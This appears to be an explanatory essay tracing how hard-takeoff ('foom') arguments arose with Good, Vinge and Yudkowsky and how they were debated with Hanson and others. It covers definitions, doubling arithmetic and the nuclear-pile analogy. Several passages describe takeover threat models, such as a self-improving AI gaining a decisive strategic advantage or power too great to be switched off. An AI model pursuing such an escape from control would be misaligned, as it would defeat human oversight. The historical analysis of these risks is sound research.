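# Hard takeoff as the early default in AI risk arguments, and the later shift to continuous takeoff

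## What do "hard takeoff" and "continuous takeoff" mean?

In discussions of AI risk, a *takeoff* is the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI with overwhelming influence on the world. A *hard takeoff*, nicknamed "foom", would take between hours and weeks, and people who use the term usually imagine it happening within a single AI project. In a *continuous takeoff*, each level of capability follows a slightly lower level that already has large effects on the world, though the whole process may still be fast. Much of the early writing on AI risk, from the 1990s onward, treated a hard takeoff as the default, but in the late 2010s many safety researchers came to expect a continuous one.

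Both ideas go back to an argument that the British statistician I. J. Good made in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

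Good's argument depends on this step repeating, which he left implicit. Ord (2026) spells it out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*: one AI builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better at AI research than the one before. This loop is usually called *recursive self-improvement*. Ord uses the term broadly, for everything from people doing nearly all the work with a little help from AI to AI doing all of it, and he includes cases where the gains soon fade. In this sense the loop already exists in a small way, since companies use AI to help write the code for new AI. An intelligence explosion happens only if the loop also produces a large acceleration.

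Good's passage gives no timetable, so it is consistent with either an intelligence explosion over one weekend in one laboratory or one that takes thirty years and involves a whole industry.

Four people supplied most of the terms for debating whether takeoff would be hard or continuous. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who co-founded the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), debated the question on a blog in 2008. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* (2014). The researcher Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI on making AI systems do what people intend, then founded the Alignment Research Center.

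### Duration, jumps and locality

People often use one adjective, such as "hard" or "continuous," to answer three separate questions about AI takeoff: how long it lasts, whether it includes a jump in capabilities, and whether it happens in one place. This causes a good deal of confusion.

Even durations are hard to compare, because authors have measured them between different start and end points. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length study of how to build an AI that stays benevolent however capable it becomes, contrasted a slow takeoff, "months or years to transhumanity", with a hard one, "weeks or hours to superintelligence". The slow takeoff is measured to a lower level of capability, because a mind can exceed the human level long before it counts as superintelligent.

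Bostrom measured takeoff from when a machine reaches roughly human level to when it reaches "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above the combined intellect of present-day humanity. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to his book, lists two landmarks between these points: a "crossover", after which the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and then the point where one system matches the whole of human civilization. An AI could plausibly become impossible to stop well before it reaches strong superintelligence. If so, a takeoff that lasts two years by Bostrom's measure would leave people less than two years to react.

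Takeoff speed can also be measured by something other than calendar time. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (Barnett, 2020), which catalogues about a dozen uses of the term, describes Tobias Baumann's proposal to track how quickly autonomous AI systems take over a share of world economic activity. Baumann also allows time to be measured by the pace of economic or political change, so that a year of upheaval counts as longer than a quiet one.

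Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, uses *discontinuity* to mean an advance that pushes a measure of progress well above what the earlier trend predicted. She measures its size in years, so a twenty-year discontinuity brings twenty years of progress at the old rate all at once. Barnett inverted this definition, calling a takeoff continuous if it roughly matches what someone would have expected by extending past progress.

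He also records that some people disliked that and preferred "gradual" or "incremental", because a curve can be mathematically continuous and still shoot almost straight up. "Past progress" has a worse problem, because somebody in 1800 who extended the trend of the previous century would have missed the pace of the next one. The other definition of continuity is based on precursors instead of the trend. Takeoff is continuous if somebody had a slightly weaker system before the very powerful one, and the weaker system had already changed the world a good deal. The two definitions usually agree, but not always.

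Yudkowsky's hard takeoff is also local, meaning that a single AI quickly becomes so competent that the rest of the world can no longer control it. A lead large enough to let one actor dominate the world is called a *decisive strategic advantage*. Hanson instead expected gains to spread, so that no project or small set of projects would outstrip everyone else.

This has earned Hanson a reputation for believing in slow progress, which is only half deserved, because he rejected the idea that a hard takeoff would be local but still expected much of its speed. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, presents his view as gradual, with inventions leading to further inventions over decades or centuries, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. Barnett warns against mistaking this for a belief in slow progress. Hanson has also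 argued that machine intelligence, especially in the form of detailed computer copies of human brains, could make the economy double within months.

The opposite combination is just as easy to imagine. A secret state project could improve its AI steadily for fifteen years and still end up ahead of everyone else.

Common definitions of takeoff combine properties such as speed, abruptness and locality, which tends to hide cases where one occurs without the others. *AI takeoff*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, defines a hard takeoff as fast, abrupt and local, lasting anywhere from minutes to months. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) begins by contrasting "a breakthrough within a small group" with a continuous and more widely distributed acceleration, which ties the jump to the small group. A reader who accepts one part of either definition can easily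 assume that the rest follows.

### How the labels moved

Even people who meant only duration did not mean the same durations by "slow" and "fast".

| | "Slow" | In between | "Hard" or "fast" | What the author measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | Months or years | No label | Weeks or hours ("hard") | Time to transhumanity (slow) or to superintelligence (hard) |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Decades or centuries | Months or years ("moderate") | Minutes to days ("fast") | Time from human level to strong superintelligence |
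| Christiano, 2018 | World output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year | No label | The one-year doubling comes first ("fast") | Growth of the world economy |

A six-month climb from human level to superintelligence is slow in the terms of 2001 and moderate in those of 2014. A three-week climb is hard by Yudkowsky's definition and falls into a gap in Bostrom's scheme, between days and months. Two people could therefore agree that takeoff will be slow while one, who heard the phrase in 2001, means months and the other, who learned it from Bostrom, means decades.

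The two entries in Yudkowsky's row come from a table of cautious assumptions. A cautious forecaster would assume a "slow" takeoff, while a cautious designer of safe AI should plan for a "hard" one, which Yudkowsky also thought likelier. Bostrom's durations had more success as common usage. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) describes his durations as seemingly in line with common usage, but criticizes the criteria for saying that a takeoff has happened as still vague.

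Christiano's criterion was meant to remove that vagueness. It compares two periods of world economic growth, one in which output doubles in four years and one in which it doubles in a single year. Doubling over four years at a steady rate means growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year means growth of 100%. Both rates are far outside modern experience. At 3% a year, roughly the pace of recent decades, output takes about 23 years to double.

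A takeoff can count as "slow" here even if the world goes from ordinary growth to a one-year doubling of output within five years. Suppose that world output grows by 3% in an ordinary year and then by 10%, 20%, 35%, 50% and 100% in the next five. Over the first four of those five years, output multiplies by 1.10 × 1.20 × 1.35 × 1.50, or about 2.7. This takeoff is slow because output more than doubles in a complete four-year interval before the first one-year doubling. If growth were instead 3%, 3%, 10%, 30% and then 100%, output would rise by only about half in the four years before the one-year doubling, and the takeoff would be fast.

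Christiano added that the same pattern should hold at other scales, with an eight-year doubling (9% a year) before a two-year doubling (41% a year). AI Impacts checked estimates of world output for exceptions, meaning cases where output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found one apparent exception between 4000 and 3000 BC, when output doubled in a thousand years, and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming. Records for these periods are sparse. AI Impacts did not find an exception in the Industrial Revolution, so even a change that large can count as "slow" on this test.

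World output might never double within a year, however intelligent AI becomes, and neither of Christiano's labels describes that possibility well. Barnett calls it "no takeoff". It is one reason why a test based on output cannot also serve as a test of how intelligent AI is. There is a separate dispute about whether output would reflect AI's influence in time.

### Fast without a jump

The difference between speed and a jump is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a single score could measure what an AI can do, although nobody has an agreed unit for intelligence. If the score doubles every five weeks or so, it will rise about a thousandfold in a year, because ten doublings multiply it by 1,024.

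That growth is both very fast and continuous. Five weeks before any given system, there was a system half as good, and five weeks before that, one a quarter as good. People could study the weaker systems for signs of trouble if they worked quickly. If the score instead stayed flat for ten years and then rose a thousandfold overnight, the total gain would be the same, but there would be a discontinuity, and nobody would have had a half-as-good system to study.

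A third curve is continuous by one definition but not by the other. The score doubles every two years for a long time and then, from one day to the next, starts doubling every five weeks. It still passes through every level, so anyone who looks for precursors will call the curve continuous. Yet within a year the score gains what would have taken twenty years on the old trend, so the takeoff is not continuous by Barnett's definition, which relies on that trend. Because only the rate of progress jumps, two people could agree about every point on the curve and still disagree about whether to call it continuous.

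Speed also affects locality, even without a jump in capability. If capability doubles every two years, a rival three months behind has a system about 8% weaker than the leader's. If it doubles every five weeks, the leader's system is between five and six times as capable as that rival's. Ord counts this widening gap among the dangers of recursive self-improvement because it makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. There is therefore some reason to treat the questions together, although a large lead in capability does not by itself amount to control of the world.

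*Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, also on Astral Codex Ten, compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down safely. It discusses a forecast by Tom Davidson, who modelled takeoff in terms of computing power. He expected what people had been calling a "slow" takeoff, with about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, and significantly superhuman systems within another year.

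Raemon (2024), in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, objected to the term "slow takeoff" because a smooth takeoff might well finish earlier by the calendar than a sharp one. AI helps to build better AI from early on in a smooth takeoff, but only near the end in a sharp one. Raemon feared that policymakers would hear "slow" and conclude that they had plenty of time, and proposed "smooth" and "sharp", or the older "soft" and "hard", instead. Some commenters wanted to give up such pairs. One noted that "slow" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another. Another suggested naming the unit, as in a "days-long", "months-long" or "years-long" takeoff.

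## How did a hard takeoff become the expected case?

In the 1990s people associated the idea of a sudden takeoff mainly with Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. Vinge called the arrival of superhuman intelligence "the Singularity". His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion piece in *Omni* magazine as his first attempt at the subject in print. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, became the version people quoted. In it he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He added that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

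Vinge expected a fast takeoff because of an analogy with evolution. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection allows, because each change has to be tested in the real world. People can run through "what ifs" in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge thought that minds able to run such simulations at much higher speeds would be as far ahead of people as people are of animals. He also saw no reason why those minds would not create still more intelligent ones in even less time, the runaway process Good had described in 1965.

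Vinge quoted Good's passage and added a timetable. He wrote that the change might come "in the blink of an eye", and that the trigger might surprise even the researchers responsible, who would think they were only adjusting some parameters. He said he could offer only analogies, chiefly the rise of humankind, for what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two) after that".

That analogy is a reason to expect acceleration, but it gives little basis for estimating how much. Human thought is far faster than natural selection, yet people needed tens of thousands of years to get from stone tools to computers. Vinge offered no calculation to show that "faster" meant "a day or two".

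He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence, rather than assuming that one AI project would produce it: computers, large networks together with their users, very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. He thought that amplifying human intelligence would very likely be easier than building an AI from scratch. He also described how the Singularity might never happen. Some people at a 1992 workshop suspected that the hardware of the day was as much as ten orders of magnitude less powerful than the brain. If they were right, hardware progress might level off before matching the brain, because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work.

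Vinge was using the phrase "hard takeoff" by September 1998 on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people with high hopes for radical technology. His messages appear in *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). He thought the most likely outcome was a "very hard takeoff with fine-grained distribution", meaning a fast takeoff that grows out of many small, linked systems rather than a single one. He ranked no Singularity at all second, because programmers might never learn to manage complexity. He called the whole ranking a foolish bet.

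### Two years, one year, six months

Yudkowsky used arithmetic to support the expectation of a fast takeoff. By November 1996 he was telling the Extropians list that computer power doubles every two years. Leitl (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, replied that this was not true because progress came in jumps and memory bandwidth was hardly rising. Yudkowsky used the claim in an online essay that he revised for years. The last known version is *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (Yudkowsky, 2001). Hanson quoted the central passage of an earlier version during the 1998 discussion.

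At the old rate of progress, Yudkowsky wrote, computers would match human brains in around 2035. Suppose that the researchers who make computers faster are by then computers themselves. They work for two years and double the speed of computers. They now think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes them one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

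Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, so computing power would become infinite on a definite date, a point mathematicians call a singularity. Ordinary exponential growth never reaches a singularity. For example, a quantity that doubles every two years is only four times as large after four years.

A rule with no jump in it can produce a hard takeoff, because nearly all of the growth comes at the end. After three and a half years the machines are eight times as fast as at the start, and all the remaining doublings take place in the next six months. The eleventh doubling would take about 17 hours and the twentieth about two minutes.

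It does so only if thinking speed is the only limit on research. In those two minutes somebody would have to design a new generation of computers, manufacture it, and move the researchers onto it. Suppose instead that each doubling takes 21 months of thinking, which speeds up, and three months of manufacturing, which does not. The first doubling still takes 24 months, but the next takes 13.5, the one after that 8.25, and the intervals approach three months. Computers would then become about sixteen times faster every year. That is extremely rapid, but their speed never becomes infinite, and there is always a machine half as fast from three months earlier.

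The arithmetic also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thought. If each one took twice as much thought as the last, the researchers' added speed would only offset the added work, and computers would keep doubling in speed every two years.

Hanson checked the rule against history. He noted that the human population had tripled since 1930, but the time hardware took to double had not shrunk to match. Nor would anyone expect that time to halve if companies doubled the number of hardware researchers the following year. These examples are better evidence about adding researchers than about speeding them up, because extra engineers may get in each other's way or have to wait for the same result, while a team that thinks twice as fast finishes every step of its thinking in half the time. But Hanson's examples do show that nobody could simply assume progress was proportional to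 effort.

Damien Sullivan, another participant, added that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next. He could see why this feedback would give exponential growth, but not why it would give an explosion.

Yudkowsky immediately stopped defending the arithmetic. He replied that he had meant it to illustrate positive feedback and that it was not a plausible scenario, because nothing guaranteed that the doublings would continue forever or that AIs would have the same abilities as people. He still thought it erred on the slow side, because it left out quantum computing, nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) and the possibility of better thinking as opposed to faster thinking. He thought that with computing power equal to a human brain and a team on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could build a transhuman AI within five years, and that the Singularity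 would follow "between one hour and one year later". The upper end of that range is well beyond the "weeks or hours" he gave for a hard takeoff in 2001.

### The critics of 1998

Hanson organized the discussion by inviting 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, and two weeks of open argument followed on the Extropians list (Hanson, 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). The thirteen responses make up *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (Brin, Broderick, Hanson and colleagues, 1998).

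In his own comment, Hanson considered an engineer who keeps making itself 1% smarter. Its intelligence can reach infinity in a finite time if each 1% is as hard to gain as the last. But Hanson expected people and machines to make the easiest improvements first. Students learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable ideas early, so each extra year of schooling helps less. Average IQ scores had risen steadily for decades without accelerating. Computer tools had in effect made chip engineers much smarter, yet Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, had not sped up, because chips had become harder to design.

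Hanson also argued, as an economist, that if calculations become cheaper once, because minds are smarter or run on faster clocks, output would jump once but would not necessarily keep growing faster from then on. He did not rule out explosive growth, but he expected it much later. *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts* summarizes a June 1998 paper in which he argued that the world economy has a slow mode of growth and a fast one, and that historical trends might bring the fast one in "roughly another century and a half".

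The philosopher Max More accepted that human-level AI would come but doubted that it would quickly build something smarter, since people already have human-level intelligence and have not managed to do so. He argued that even a sudden leap in intelligence would change the world gradually, because a superintelligence would need money and experimental results and would have to work with much slower organizations. "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity," More wrote. He thought enormous gains in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries. This is close to what AI safety researchers would call continuous takeoff twenty years later.

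Yudkowsky thought this was the best objection anybody had raised. In *Singularity Analysis* (1998), he answered it with a rough model of how a program might improve itself. In the short run, the program has a fixed amount of computing power. If it becomes more intelligent, it can rewrite its code to use that power more efficiently, which makes it more intelligent again. If each round of rewriting brings half the gain of the round before, all the later rounds together add only as much as the first, and the program stalls. If each round brings at least as much as the last, the program keeps improving.

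Yudkowsky guessed that a program would stall while it could only tune its existing parts, and would break through once it understood its own architecture well enough to design new ones. His only precedent was for the stall, and it was EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. Yudkowsky considered EURISKO the best existing attempt at a self-improving AI, but it could not program itself to work in new domains.

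He then strengthened More's case by observing that all humans have roughly the same level of intelligence, which might mean that every mind gets stuck there. He replied that genes and early development wire the human brain, and neither improves when the person gets smarter, so the human level doesn't show where a program that redesigns itself would stall. He expected a bottleneck and then "a sharp snap upwards" that would begin below human intelligence and quickly pass it. If a program did get stuck at the human level, he thought it would break through within ten years.

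This answer removes one reason to expect progress to stall at the human level. It gives much less reason to expect the snap, because nobody had a self-improving program whose successive gains they could measure. Yudkowsky subtitled the essay "A Series of Educated Guesses" and conceded several times that More could be right.

### Seed AI and the Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, describes what he called a *seed AI*, a program that starts out less intelligent than a person and redesigns itself repeatedly until it surpasses people. On this view, a takeoff could start from a program that nobody would find alarming.

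At this time Yudkowsky hoped for a hard takeoff. In his 1998 comment on Vinge, he warned readers that his first allegiance was to the Singularity, not to humanity. He thought superintelligent minds would be better than people at working out what is good, and more likely to act on it. He also had a practical reason for wanting AI soon, because he feared that nanotechnology would lead to a war that could wipe out humanity. He wanted a seed AI by 2010, or preferably 2005, before that could happen. He thought the period of partly superhuman technology before the Singularity was dangerous, and that a quick takeoff through AI would avoid it.

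Vinge worried from the start that superhuman minds might wipe people out. Yudkowsky believed in a hard takeoff before he began to worry about what a fast AI would do, which is evidence against the suspicion that he adopted the idea because it made AI sound more dangerous. His belief could still have been wishful thinking, since he wanted a hard takeoff in the 1990s.

In *The next 100 months*, Yudkowsky (1999) set out the timeline he hoped for. "Nothing much happens" between 1999 and 2007. In July 2007, the Singularity Institute asks to use the planet's spare computing power for a day, then announces in a jargon-filled press release that it is testing an AI.

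The idea that a single project would build the AI came later than the idea that takeoff would be fast. In the original *Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky argued that a true mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding. He wanted volunteers to develop the core software openly and an industry to grow around it, as had happened with the World Wide Web. After the Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000, he added a note that much of this was obsolete. Under the new plan, a private research team would design the seed AI in three stages. He attributed the change largely to a better understanding of seed AI, which might require fewer resources than he had thought, and he kept the industry plan as a fallback. A new nonprofit could also hope to pay for only a small team, which may have made the revised plan easier to believe.

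### Two reasons to plan for a hard takeoff

By June 2001, when the Institute published *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky was treating the same fast takeoff as a problem for designers. He gave two reasons for planning around it, which support different conclusions.

One is engineering caution, which Yudkowsky explained with a toll bridge. A cautious forecast of the bridge's revenue assumes half the expected traffic. A cautious plan for its strength assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. That is why a cautious designer of AI plans for a faster takeoff, and a more powerful machine, than a cautious forecaster expects. An AI that stays benevolent when it has advanced nanotechnology will probably also be safe in charge of traffic lights, but the reverse may not hold. He set out the two kinds of caution side by side:

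| | Cautious forecaster | Cautious designer |
|---|---|---|
| How the AI improves | Slowly, with human help or real-world tests | Rapidly, by redesigning itself, perhaps with no human input |
| Where takeoff can begin | Near human-level intelligence | In a self-modifying system without general intelligence |
| How long it takes | Months or years | Weeks or hours |
| What the AI's good behaviour must survive | Minor changes to its mind | Drastic changes to its mind |
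| Its position in the world | It must cooperate with people to succeed | It has its own nanotechnology and need not bargain |
| What happens after a mistake | Someone can pull the plug on the first version | The first version must contain no unrecoverable error |

Yudkowsky labelled the last entry for the designer "Get it right the first time". He did not derive it from the earlier entries, but they suggest a reason for it. If an AI goes from less than general intelligence to its own nanotechnology within hours, its makers never get to study a version that is only slightly dangerous. By the time they notice a mistake, they can no longer switch the AI off. Under the forecaster's assumptions, they can fix the same mistake in the next version. The requirement depends on power as well as speed, because people could still turn off an AI that became brilliant overnight but had no means of acting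 on the world.

He supported this argument with a calculation about stakes. A few million lives depend on a traffic-control AI, while an AI with advanced nanotechnology could affect billions. He wrote that, by strict arithmetic, a 0.1% chance of the nanotechnology case should weigh as much as a 100% chance of the traffic-control case. He did not consider himself bound by such arithmetic, but he thought the point was valid.

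Yudkowsky pictured an "ultrarapid takeoff" partly because it was the conservative assumption and the one with the highest stakes, but also because, he wrote, "I think it's actually the most likely scenario". His "default" case was a single seed AI that becomes superintelligent and gains, at least potentially, almost absolute physical power over the world. He did not argue for this at length in *Creating Friendly AI*. He mentioned self-improvement, the ease of adding hardware, and the speed of transistors compared with neurons, and referred readers to his other writings on seed AI.

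Caution can justify a rule that designers should prepare for a hard takeoff, just as an engineer can build a bridge to carry tanks without predicting that tanks will come. But caution is not evidence of how likely a hard takeoff is, whether there will be warning signs from weaker systems first, or whether one project will pull ahead of the others. Only the belief that a hard takeoff is likely supports those predictions, so anyone who loses that belief has to give them up or find new grounds for them.

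Someone who thinks a hard takeoff has a 5% chance, rather than 80%, still has good reason to ask whether a design would survive one. But the bridge analogy makes this caution look easier than it is, because extra steel costs money and does no other harm. Planning for a hard takeoff could do a lot of harm if it led designers to neglect methods that work by testing weaker systems and correcting them. Yudkowsky himself recommended overdesign "especially when it costs very little", and warned that engineers can make their assumptions so conservative that the problem becomes impossible.

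AI may also lack a single worst case comparable to a bridge's heaviest load. A second table in *Creating Friendly AI* lists a single AI as the less cautious assumption and many AIs with differing goals as the more cautious one. Yudkowsky's "default" was therefore the easier case by his own standard, at least in this respect. A design that keeps one rapidly improving AI benevolent might not work for many slower ones built by competing companies, so a designer guided only by caution would prepare for both.

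The calculation about stakes has a similar limit, because it compares a superintelligent AI with one that runs traffic lights. A slow takeoff can also end in superintelligence, with just as many lives at stake, so the calculation gives no extra weight to a fast takeoff.

### Kurzweil and the three schools

The best-known alternative came from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who used the word "singularity" differently, to mean a period of extremely rapid technological change. He expected it around 2045, based on extending long-running exponential trends. In his view, superhuman AI would continue the exponential trend, as earlier technologies had. Yudkowsky's arithmetic starts with the same regular doubling, but he expected the trend to break once AI replaced human researchers, because he thought it reflected the speed at which humans work.

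In a 2007 essay on "singularity schools", Yudkowsky complained that people were mixing up several different ideas. He put Kurzweil in the school of accelerating change, which holds that technological progress follows a smooth and fairly predictable curve. Vinge belonged to the "event horizon" school, which holds that nobody can foresee a world run by minds smarter than ours. Good and Yudkowsky himself belonged to the third school, the intelligence explosion. The stronger versions of these ideas conflict. Extending a curve to forecast the future as far as 2045 assumes that the future is predictable, which the event horizon school denies, and an explosion caused by self-improvement need not follow a smooth curve.

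For each school he also separated a core claim from a bolder one. The core claim of the intelligence explosion was that smarter minds can make still smarter minds, which creates a feedback loop. The bolder claim was that the loop would then run away at great speed. Many of those who later moved to continuous takeoff accepted the core claim but not the bolder one.

### Was the expectation inherited?

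Yudkowsky got the picture of a hard takeoff from Vinge, but not the argument for it, because Vinge offered hardly any argument. When Hanson pressed him in 1998, Vinge reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that progress would be harder to understand afterwards. Neither claim is about how fast progress would be. Hanson gave up, writing that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how fast the changes would come and was unwilling to defend them.

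Five days earlier, Yudkowsky had offered to make the case for Vinge's view on his behalf. In a passage quoted by Hanson (1998) in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky called the view correct but too abstract to debate without a specific model. Yudkowsky (1998) explained in a reply under the same title that Vinge was busy, and that "if _I_ support his vision with a coherent analysis, that counts too". Hanson thought the analysis relied on assumptions too unusual for it to stand in for whatever Vinge had meant.

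So Yudkowsky was looking for arguments for a conclusion he already considered correct. This does not make the arguments bad, and he worked hard on them, but others had difficulty checking them. He told the list that the valid reasons for expecting a very fast trajectory were "accessible only through technical knowledge". Hanson replied in *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* that he had enough technical background to follow any reasons Yudkowsky offered. He had skimmed many of Yudkowsky's web pages, and the closest thing he had found to an analysis of speed was the essay with the two-year doublings, which Yudkowsky would soon describe as an illustration.

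People who came later can more accurately be said to have inherited the expectation of a hard takeoff. *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2*, a draft chapter from 2010 or later, names a line of earlier writers that includes Good, Vinge and Yudkowsky, and says that nobody had yet published a brief, systematic review of the issues. The LessWrong Wiki's *Singularity paper*, a plan for a formal article, lists the material its contributors hoped to build the argument from. Much of it is Yudkowsky's web pages and blog posts, including several from his 2008 debate with Hanson. A newcomer could learn the conclusion quickly, but would have had to assemble the argument for it from sources like these.

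## Why did Yudkowsky expect self-improvement to explode, and why did Hanson doubt it?

Ten years after the argument on the Extropians list, Hanson and Yudkowsky took up the question again on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. They exchanged a first pair of posts on 23 June 2008. The main debate began on 12 November, when Hanson posted a puzzle about an imaginary company, and ran into December. They answered each other in posts and comments, and Carl Shulman, who wrote on AI risk, and the economist James Miller contributed guest posts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later collected the exchange in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), together with a transcript of a live debate from 2011.

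On 18 November Hanson wrote that he and Yudkowsky seemed to agree that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, that its impact would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should already be thinking about how to make it friendly. They disagreed most about a scenario in which a single AI, written by programmers, goes "suddenly and without warning" from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson gave this less than a 1% chance and thought Yudkowsky gave it more than 10%.

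The scenario requires both a project that leaves everyone else behind and a very fast takeoff. Yudkowsky began his argument for that speed with the history of life.

### Search, and what does the searching

Yudkowsky treated intelligence and natural selection as two examples of *optimization*, a search that hits very small targets. Randomly jumbled car parts will almost never form something that can travel. Engineers routinely build working cars, and the improbability of getting one by chance is a measure of their power. This power is counted in bits, with each extra bit halving the share of random arrangements that would do as well. Forty bits corresponds to the best result from about a trillion (2^40) random tries. Yudkowsky would not expect to find a thousand-bit result by luck anywhere in the universe.

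He then asked what had done the searching at each stage of history. For about nine billion years, nothing searched. A star that burned unusually long did not make the next star more likely to do so. Then a molecule began to copy itself with occasional errors, some of the faulty copies were better at copying, and each success became the starting point for the next. Natural selection needs millions of years to produce complex new machinery. Animal brains work faster, but what a cat learns is lost when it dies. People pass on what they learn, and a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

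In all these cases, Yudkowsky argued, the process doing the searching hardly changes while its products improve. Evolution makes better cats, but this does not make evolution itself work better. Scientists build on earlier science with the same kind of brain the first farmers had. He called the part that stays the same a protected level. A few inventions had altered it slightly, such as sex, which lets natural selection recombine genes, and writing, which changes how people think. An AI that understood its own design could rewrite all of it, so each gain could improve the process that produces gains. He called this *recursion*, and thought it would break the pattern that had held since the first self-copying molecule.

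Yudkowsky used human evolution to argue against the expectation that each improvement would be harder to find than the last. Selection pressure on our ancestors had been roughly constant, and equal steps in brain design do not seem to have taken exponentially longer. He later wrote that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, though he called this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified. This is evidence against the idea that intelligence in general gets exponentially harder to improve, but it covers only the range up to the human level, and engineers may struggle with changes that natural selection made easily.

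### Two programs that stalled

In late November Yudkowsky listed five reasons to expect discontinuity, which he called cascades, cycles, insight, recursion and magic. In a cascade, one improvement makes others possible. He guessed that in human evolution, a better understanding of other minds led to language, language led to politics, and politics gave the quick-witted an advantage. In a cycle, the gains from one round go into the next, as when a firm reinvests its profits. Insight is abstract knowledge that lets someone skip most of a search.

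"Magic" stood for whatever a smarter mind might invent that people cannot yet imagine. Victorians asked about the future would have described flying machines and gigantic engines, but not nanotechnology. Such failures of imagination are a good reason to be less sure about the future, but they do not clearly favor a fast takeoff, because people can also fail to imagine obstacles.

Recursion was the hardest item to illustrate. *Recursion, Magic* (Yudkowsky, 2008) discusses two programs, both of which stalled. One is an optimizing compiler, which translates a programmer's code into machine instructions and looks for ways to make them run faster. Suppose it works on its own code and becomes 20% faster. It can then get through more of its search in the same time, so the next version is 24% faster than the original, and the one after that 24.8%. The total never passes 25%. Each round adds only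 a fifth as much speed as the round before, so the multiplier from one round to the next, which Yudkowsky called *k*, is 0.2.

The other program is Lenat's EURISKO, which Yudkowsky had already used in 1998 as his example of a stall. It used rules of thumb for tasks such as designing fleets in the war game Traveller, at which it became champion. It also had rules for inventing rules, and these could change one another. It began with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to investigating cases close to the extremes. Yudkowsky thought EURISKO was in this respect more recursive than people or natural selection. Yet it ran out of useful changes, even though Lenat helped it discard bad rules.

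Yudkowsky's explanation was that EURISKO lacked insight, so it changed itself either blindly or by simple procedures. Some commenters pointed out that Lenat had his own explanation, which had led him to spend years on Cyc, a project to enter human knowledge into a computer piece by piece. Yudkowsky considered Cyc a waste of Lenat's life.

The most recursive program anyone in the debate could name had therefore stalled. Yudkowsky's explanation is plausible, but it makes his theory hard to test. He expected a self-improving system to barely improve below some threshold and to explode above it, so he could explain any stalled program by saying it was below the threshold.

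### The nuclear pile

Yudkowsky borrowed the letter *k* from nuclear physics and worked through the comparison in detail in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. In a pile of uranium, *k* is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in the current one.

If *k* is 0.99, a thousand neutrons lead to 990, then to about 980, and the chain dies out. Counting every generation, each original neutron accounts for 100 in total, or 1,000 if *k* is 0.999. A pile with a steady trickle of new neutrons becomes much more active as *k* approaches 1 but still settles at a fixed level, whereas above 1 its activity keeps growing.

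Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago saw both kinds of behaviour on 2 December 1942. They pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of the first such pile a few inches at a time, and each time the neutron count rose and levelled off. Then Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted the count would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later, an increase of about 16,000 times.

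The value of *k* was only 1.0006. At that rate, the reaction needs about 1,155 generations to double. It doubled in two minutes, so a generation lasted about a tenth of a second on average. Most neutrons come out the moment an atom splits, but about 0.6% come out later, as the fragments decay. Without these late neutrons, *k* would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. The reaction could therefore grow only as fast as the late neutrons arrived, which gave Fermi time to watch his instruments.

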